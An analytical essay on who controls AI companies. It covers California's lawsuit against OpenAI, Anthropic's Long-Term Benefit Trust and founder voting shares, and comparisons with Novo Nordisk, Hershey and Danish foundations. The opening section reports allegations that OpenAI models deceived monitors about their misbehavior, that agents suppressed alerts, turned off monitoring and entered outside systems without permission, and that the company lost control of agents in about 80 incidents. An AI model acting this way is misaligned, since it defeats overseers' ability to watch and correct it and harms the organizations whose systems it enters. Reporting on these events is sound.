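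After the Hugging Face attack, California began an investigation, and in October 2026 Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI. On November 16 the office filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the Foundation, the company and up to 100 others whom the state may name later.

The state makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. Those systems included Australian government websites, where OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data in June 2026. The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable harm to a whole community or a large number of people.

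Both claims rest on laws that would apply equally to a company with no charity in charge, rather than on a breach of the memorandum or of the directors' duties to the charity.

The state's choice to allege an unfair business practice, rather than a breach of the mission-only rule, was probably sensible. It can prove an unfair practice by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what OpenAI did, while proving that the directors broke the rule would require showing what they were thinking. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had built models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior." The complaint also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

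Bonta's public statement comes closer to accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta blaming a company culture that put "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety and accountability. If OpenAI's directors had knowingly made that choice, they would have broken the mission-only rule, but the state can win its case without proving that they did.

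OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done, and would keep working with the attorney general. OpenAI has a point, because Anthropic's and Meta's models have also entered outside systems without permission, but this is a better reason to sue more companies than to drop this case. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

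The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, but these matter far less than the court order. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI reported losing control of its agents as a violation, the two organizations would owe about $400,000 in total. If it counted each of the 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack, they would owe $85 million, less than OpenAI takes in from customers in a day.

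A good court order could require OpenAI to run its monitors on every dangerous test and to report each escape within days, which the Foundation apparently hasn't achieved. But the order may come late. California's public nuisance case against former makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. OpenAI expects to build AGI in much less time than that, so the state would need a preliminary order or an early settlement.

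Having the Foundation as a defendant is awkward because the attorney general is supposed to protect charitable assets, and any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money meant for the public. But including the Foundation might let the court require its safety committee to use powers that are now optional, such as reviewing high-risk tests before they start.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest, whatever their legal structure. California's choice of claims is consistent with this view. When the state wanted to change how OpenAI tests its models, it used laws that would work just as well against Google. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. The charity's mission does not appear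 to be central to any of these cases.

### The annual report

The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to report publicly on its public purpose every year, while Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report only every two years and only to its shareholders. The natural deadline for OpenAI's first report was October 28, 2026, a year after the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain found no report in September 2026, and it is unclear whether the company met the deadline.

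The memorandum doesn't require an independent audit of the report or list the subjects it must cover. OpenAI could fill the report with descriptions of the Foundation's grants and stories about patients and students, and still argue that it had demonstrated progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain asked for more concrete information, such as when the safety committee had used its powers, how the committee learned of security incidents, and how much money and staff it had.

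Those details would help the attorneys general as well as the public. California can sue a company for misleading the public under the Unfair Competition Law, without relying on the memorandum. If OpenAI wrote that the safety committee had reviewed every high-risk test, and the committee hadn't, the state would have a specific false statement to take to court. OpenAI's lawyers know this, and while they are defending a lawsuit about its past safety statements, they will probably advise the company to write as little as possible.

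## Other companies controlled by bodies with little or no equity

The OpenAI Foundation controls a company in which it owns less than a quarter of the shares. At Anthropic, the body that elects most of the directors has no financial stake in the company. Older foundations have controlled large businesses for decades with about 30% of the capital, so there is a much longer record of how such owners use their power.

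### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It is a purpose trust, which means its trustees pursue an aim rather than hold property for the benefit of particular people, as they would in an ordinary trust. It shares the company's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust is not a charity, has no endowment and makes no grants.

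The trust's power comes from a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before going public, this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The share carries no economic rights and generally no vote on anything else.

Anthropic's trust is about as financially independent as the law allows. If a safety delay cost Anthropic $10 billion, the trust would lose nothing, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $2.2 billion from the same delay at OpenAI. The trust also holds no warrant that rewards risk-taking and has no grantees who depend on the share price.

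The trust has fewer powers than the Foundation, though, and can't halt a model. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They choose directors and give advice. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). The trust could then ask the directors it chose to stop the transfer, or it could replace them.

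Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has not announced an equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only rule. Even the members of its board's safety and risk committee have to balance the mission against shareholders' returns.

The lawyers who designed the trust gave the trustees a right to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to its purpose, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the effort would clearly be out of proportion to the benefit. Active trustees could do a lot with this right, but the trust has no money of its own, so it depends on the company for staff to analyze what it receives.

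### Anthropic's case for the trust

In 2023, Anthropic based its argument for the trust on externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A customer who dislikes Claude can stop paying for it, but someone infected by an AI-designed virus never had a contract with Anthropic or a chance to negotiate one. Shareholders elect, remove and sue an ordinary company's directors, so nobody in that system represents the infected person. The trust is supposed to act as a different kind of stockholder that takes such people's interests into account.

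Anthropic expected the trustees to leave commercial decisions alone and focus on extreme events. They might, for example, make sure executives had reasons to test a model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first.

The design also reflects the founders' time at OpenAI. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Israel told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. A spokesperson explained in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust elects directors but can't dismiss the chief executive or any other employee.

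Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive on its own, but it elects most of the board, which normally can. If the directors it elected refused to act, the trust could replace them with people who would. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that a similar crisis was possible at Anthropic. Having to act through the board makes a sudden dismissal less likely, which customers will like, but it also slows the trust down when it has a good reason to act.

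### The founders' half of the votes

Just before Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, the company created a second special share, Class F, and gave it to Founder LLC, which the seven founders own. The share has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. All holders of ordinary Class A stock share the other 49.9%.

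Issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share has no fixed number of votes. Its weight adjusts at each vote so that it always comes to 50.1%.

The founders own comparatively little of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. At that ratio, each founder has around 1.5% and all seven have about 10%. A majority of the seven decides how Founder LLC votes, so four people with about 6% of the equity can decide any general vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which wouldn't affect their votes.

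If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share generally votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has only one of the seven votes, so, unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, he can't control the company's general votes alone.

Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The founders' votes protect the company against a hostile bidder or a campaign by impatient investors. But the founders also run the company, so their votes do very little to check its management. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel's warning about people who control a company with a small part of its equity applies to the founders too. The founders' charitable pledges help only partly, since a founder can care about power or winning as much as about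 money.

The trust and the founders together choose every director. In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor planning a newspaper article called the trust the best mechanism left for holding AI founders to their mission, but described this as faint praise. The professor also worried that the founders' control could overtake the trust's after the listing. The trust still has the majority of the board on paper, but how much that matters depends on who can take it away.

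### Who can overrule the trust

In the 2023 design, the trust's powers could be changed in three ways. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise over time, as the company learned from experience and its technology became more dangerous.

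Anthropic called the last route a "failsafe" and said the trust was an experiment that might need correcting. That concern is reasonable, because five trustees who answered to nobody could badly damage a company, and a mistake in an untested legal design could be permanent.

But the failsafe also gave power to the people the trust was supposed to restrain. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety policies, objected in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company had not said how large the supermajority had to be. If the threshold was 75%, for example, and investors who wanted faster growth held 80% of the votes, those investors could have taken away the trustees' power if the trustees used it against them.

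Stein-Perlman later obtained the company's certificate from the state of Delaware. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reported that changing the trust's rights in the certificate required approval from at least 75% of the board as well as a stockholder vote. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the trust had elected three, any two of them could block a change.

This is real protection, but it covers only the certificate, which creates the Class T share. A separate trust agreement governs the trustees who hold the share, and Anthropic had not published that agreement. If stockholders could rewrite it so that they chose the trustees, they would control the trust, even though the trust would keep its share and its majority of the board. loops examined the certificate again in October 2026, found that it gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, and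 concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus filed later that month as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. The employees vote through another new class of stock, Class E, which has no economic rights and can vote only on certain matters. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity.

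In 2023, a supermajority of stockholders, which could have included large technology companies, had the power to overrule the trust. Amazon and Google now hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote, and the founders and employees have the decisive role. (Anthropic's Class N is unrelated to the OpenAI stock of the same name.) This makes the trust much safer from investors, but not from the founders and employees whose work it is supposed to oversee.

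In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave for Microsoft to get their chief executive back. At Anthropic, the founders and employees might be able to overrule the trust by voting instead.

The employees' votes could also protect the trust. If the founders wanted to weaken it to release a model that many employees considered dangerous, the employees could vote against the change. People who have pledged much of their wealth to charity may be more willing than most shareholders to give up some of it for safety, though they may also have charities in mind that need the money.

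The founders' special votes will eventually end. If Founder LLC includes fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins. When it ends, about 18 months after the number fell below three, Anthropic takes back the Class F share for nothing, and the employees' Class E shares expire. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect most of the board, and public shareholders would elect the rest.

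The board would then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would slow a takeover because a hostile shareholder couldn't replace all the directors at one meeting. Anthropic has also planned for the possible end of the Class T share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." The directors would still have to follow the company's public-purpose provisions, but nobody independent of the founders and investors would choose most of the board.

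The trust agreement also lets the company enforce the trust's duties, along with groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Stein-Perlman worried that this was a loophole, until an independent person explained that it was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. Even so, if the trustees neglected safety, the company and its investors would be the ones entitled to complain, and they are the least likely to object.

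### How the trust has used its seats

The trust gained its powers in stages. It was due to elect a majority of the board by May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the trust may have been entitled to its majority in 2025. It didn't have one until April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as its fourth director on a board of seven.

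The trust's majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of its four directors, resigned in May, and the trust hadn't replaced him by early October. That left six directors, three of them appointed by the trust. Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. So for at least four months, he and two other directors could have outvoted the trust's appointees. The trust could have prevented this by filling the vacant seat.

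Its other two directors in October were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Loops inferred that Liddell was the trust's choice, because the other seats were accounted for. These directors are experienced and may well know how to challenge a chief executive, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the safety and risk committee, and neither has the technical background of Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano at OpenAI.

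The trustees have changed in the same direction. Christiano and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, were two of the first five. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano the following April, and months later the trust had replaced neither. In October 2026, Neil Buddy Shah, the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only original trustee left. One seat was empty, and the other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

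Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. He seems right about its members' expertise, though a former central banker knows a great deal about supervising institutions that take risks with other people's money. Anthropic would reply that AI also affects wars, jobs and public health. When the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was appointed to the trust, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition. Cuéllar was no longer a trustee by October.

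There is no public case in which the trust removed a director or forced management to change a decision. This could mean that the company has given it no reason to, that it influences decisions through private advice, or that it is weak. Stein-Perlman's criticism is therefore hard to confirm or refute. The prospectus addresses part of it by showing who can overrule the trust, but the trust's ability to win a dispute remains untested.

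Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of its board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and can skip some of the usual requirements for independent committees. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations to the board. The trust still chooses its own directors, but the exemption has given management more influence over the other seats.

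### How Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark is one of the richest charitable foundations in the world. Through a holding company it owns outright, it has about 28% of the capital and about 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy.

The gap comes from two classes of shares. Each A share has ten times the votes of a B share. The foundation owns all the A shares, which are about 24% of the capital, and B shares that make up about another 4%. If every B share has one vote, the sum for each 100 shares is:

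- the foundation's votes: 24 × 10 + 4 = 244
- all votes: 24 × 10 + 76 = 316
- the foundation's part: 244 ÷ 316 = 77%

New B shares would reduce the foundation's percentage of the votes, but slowly. If Novo Nordisk issued B shares equal to one and a half times its present capital and sold none to the foundation, the foundation would still have just over half of the votes. The foundation's statutes forbid it to sell the A shares.

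In late 2025 the foundation used its votes in a dispute with Novo Nordisk's board. The company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. It had already replaced its chief executive and announced about 9,000 job cuts. The foundation also wanted a thorough change of the board, while the board preferred to add new members gradually.

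They couldn't agree, and on October 21 the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors would step down. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates on November 14. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk for 16 years and also chaired the foundation. Other investors owned 72% of the company but didn't have nearly enough votes to block the change.

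OpenAI's board gave way within five days in 2023, while Novo Nordisk's foundation won easily, partly because its opponents were directors and no large part of the staff threatened to follow them out. Much of a drug company's value is also in patents and factories, which it keeps when employees leave. And many investors shared the foundation's goal of making the company compete better with Eli Lilly. The OpenAI Foundation would face a much harder fight if it replaced directors in order to make less money, because it would lack that support from investors.

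The foundation's purpose also rarely conflicts with the business. One of its two main aims is to give the Novo companies a stable basis for their commercial and research work. The other is to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes, which it funds mostly with returns from the companies. Making Novo Nordisk more competitive serves both aims.

### The sale of Hershey that a court stopped

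In 1918 the American chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave his shares in his company to a trust for a school for orphans. In 2002 the trust held about 31% of the company's equity but 77% of the votes, through shares with ten votes each. The trust had more than half of its money in the company, and its trustees decided to sell.

Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 when the plan became public in July. The chewing gum maker Wrigley eventually offered about $12.5 billion for the company. Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, where the company was the main employer, protested loudly.

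Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked the local court that supervises trusts to block the sale, arguing that it would harm the community. Judge Warren Morgan temporarily blocked it in early September. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject Wrigley's offer and stop looking for a buyer. That autumn, the state passed a law requiring trustees in a similar position to notify the attorney general before they give up control of such a company.

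An attorney general can therefore make a charity keep control that its trustees want to sell. This matters for OpenAI because the Foundation's board can give up its Class N stock, which gives it the right to appoint directors. But Fisher acted for a town rather than the trust's beneficiaries, and he was running for governor at the time. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, two law professors, argued in the *Columbia Law Review* in 2008 that his intervention hurt the children the trust existed to serve.

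Klick and Sitkoff found that, after adjusting for market movements, Hershey's share price rose by more than 25% on news of the planned sale and fell by nearly 12% when the trustees canceled it. They estimated that the cancellation cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust that funds the school.

The estimate depends on the trust's purpose. If that was only to pay for a school, control of a chocolate company was valuable only for the income it brought, and the trustees were right to want a diversified fund. By contrast, controlling OpenAI is a large part of the Foundation's purpose, and a share price can't measure the value of that control to the public.

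The trust kept its control of the company after Pennsylvania intervened. In November 2007, after disappointing results, it replaced most of Hershey's board. The attorney general's office has also had to supervise the trustees. In 2016, after complaints about their spending and conflicts of interest, it obtained limits on their terms and pay.

### What research on Danish foundations found

Denmark has more experience with this kind of ownership than any other country. Foundations there control Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and hundreds of smaller companies. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied them since the 1990s.

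Thomsen compared the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that those owned by foundations were about as profitable as the others, grew about as fast, and had less debt. Thomsen and Caspar Rose reached a similar result for companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange in 2004. Economists had reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. Nobody can buy a foundation, its directors don't get rich when the company does well, and there are no owners to dismiss them if they are lazy.

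Foundation-owned companies also last longer than other companies. Advocates of this form of ownership often cite Thomsen's research as showing that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for at least 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. Those figures correspond to average losses of about 1.3% and 5.6% of the companies each year.

Much of this gap may arise because founders seldom set up a foundation for a business that is about to fail, so the foundation-owned group starts with companies that have already succeeded. A fair comparison would need other companies that were equally old, large and profitable when the count began. In 2018, Thomsen and three colleagues made a more careful comparison and still found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, changed owners less often, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. That fits the idea of a patient owner,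 though replacing managers less often could also be a sign of weak supervision.

The study most relevant to OpenAI is by Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann (final version 2021). They asked why some foundations supervise their companies better than others. In a sample of roughly a hundred Danish foundations and their companies, they measured "managerial distance," meaning how separate the foundation's leadership was from the company's. A foundation scored low if, for example, the same people sat on both boards.

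Companies performed better when the distance was greater. Hansmann and Thomsen's explanation is that directors who stand apart from a company judge it by its results, much as an owner would, while directors who help run it come to see its problems as its managers do. The study can't fully prove this, because well-run companies may be more likely to have separate boards. It also measured financial performance, not devotion to a mission. But if familiarity makes directors slow to notice poor profits, which appear in the accounts every quarter, it probably makes them even slower to notice a safety problem that nobody has measured.

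The OpenAI Foundation, which shares nine of its eleven directors with the company, would score very low. The Danish evidence suggests that such an overlap does more harm than good, at least in ordinary business supervision.

### Whether the mission changes the business

The Carlsberg Foundation is good evidence that a foundation can keep control of a company with a minority of the capital, even when the company needs money. Its statutes once required it to own a majority of the brewer's capital, but in 2007 it changed them to require only a quarter of the capital and a majority of the votes. Carlsberg then sold new shares to help pay for a large acquisition. The foundation's share of the capital fell from about half to about 30%, but it kept roughly three quarters of the votes.

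There is much less evidence that a foundation's public purpose changes how the company treats the public. Most of the research compares profits, debt and survival, which are the wrong measures for a charity that might need to hold back its company's best product.

Insulin prices in the United States provide a rough test of whether foundation control affects pricing. Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly and Sanofi sold most of the country's insulin, and only Novo Nordisk was controlled by a charitable foundation. For years, all three charged list prices that patients and politicians attacked as far too high. On March 1, 2023, Eli Lilly announced cuts of 70% to its most commonly prescribed insulins. Novo Nordisk announced cuts of up to 75% two weeks later, and Sanofi followed within days. All three had a financial reason to cut prices because of a coming change to the discounts that drug makers owe Medicaid,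 the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

If the foundation had made Novo Nordisk behave very differently from its rivals, the company would probably have cut insulin prices before they did, or charged less all along. It does sell human insulin in many poorer countries for about $3 a vial. The foundation may be partly responsible for that, although rivals have access programs too.

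Hershey is an even more uncomfortable case, because the trust that controls it exists to help disadvantaged children, while many of the West African farms that supply the chocolate industry use child labor. In 2001 Hershey and other large chocolate companies agreed to address the worst forms of child labor by 2005. The industry missed that deadline and later ones, and Hershey had not solved the problem any more than Mars or Nestlé had. The trust broke no duty to the children on those farms, because its legal purpose covers only the pupils of its own school. A charitable owner must pursue the purpose set out in its governing documents, but the company it controls can otherwise operate much like any other business.

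Some foundations did change how a company behaved, usually because the founder wrote specific rules. The physicist Ernst Abbe's 1896 statutes for the Carl Zeiss Foundation in Germany capped managers' pay at ten times the average worker's and gave employees rights that were rare at the time. The foundation owned the whole optics business, so there were no outside investors to object. Still, it is much easier to tell whether a salary breaks Abbe's rule than whether a decision breaks a duty to benefit humanity.

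Christa Børsting and Thomsen found in 2017 that foundation-owned companies in Denmark also tended to pay somewhat better and to offer more stable jobs. But employees can bargain with their company, unlike most of the people a dangerous AI model might hurt.

Here is how the four cases compare:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Novo Nordisk | Hershey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Controlling body** | OpenAI Foundation, a charity | Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust | Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charitable foundation | Trust for the Milton Hershey School |
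| **Its equity** | About 22–23% | None | About 28% | About 31% in 2002 |
| **Its votes** | All votes on appointing directors; about 22% on removing them | All votes on most board seats; none on general matters, where the founders have 50.1% | About 77% | About 77% in 2002 |
| **Power over the board** | Appoints all nine directors | Elects and removes a majority | Elects all directors except the employees' representatives | Elects most directors; ordinary shareholders choose one sixth |
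| **Safety veto** | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee | No | No | No |
| **Overlap of boards** | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors | None among the trustees and directors of October 2026 | The foundation's chair became the company's chair in 2025 | A few shared directors |
| **Outside enforcer** | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | The company and large, long-term stockholders | Danish Business Authority | Pennsylvania's attorney general and courts |

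The OpenAI Foundation has the strongest formal powers over safety of the four bodies, and is the only one that can stop a particular product without first replacing anyone. But it also shares by far the most directors with its company. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board and have no money at stake, but they would have to replace directors to stop a release, and the founders and employees might then overrule them.

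The disputes at Novo Nordisk and Hershey don't show how such a conflict would end. The controlling owners fought over who should run a company and whether to sell it, and in both cases one side could cite the share price in its favor. No foundation in these examples has publicly made a company give up a leading product, at a cost of billions of dollars, to protect people who were neither its customers nor its employees.
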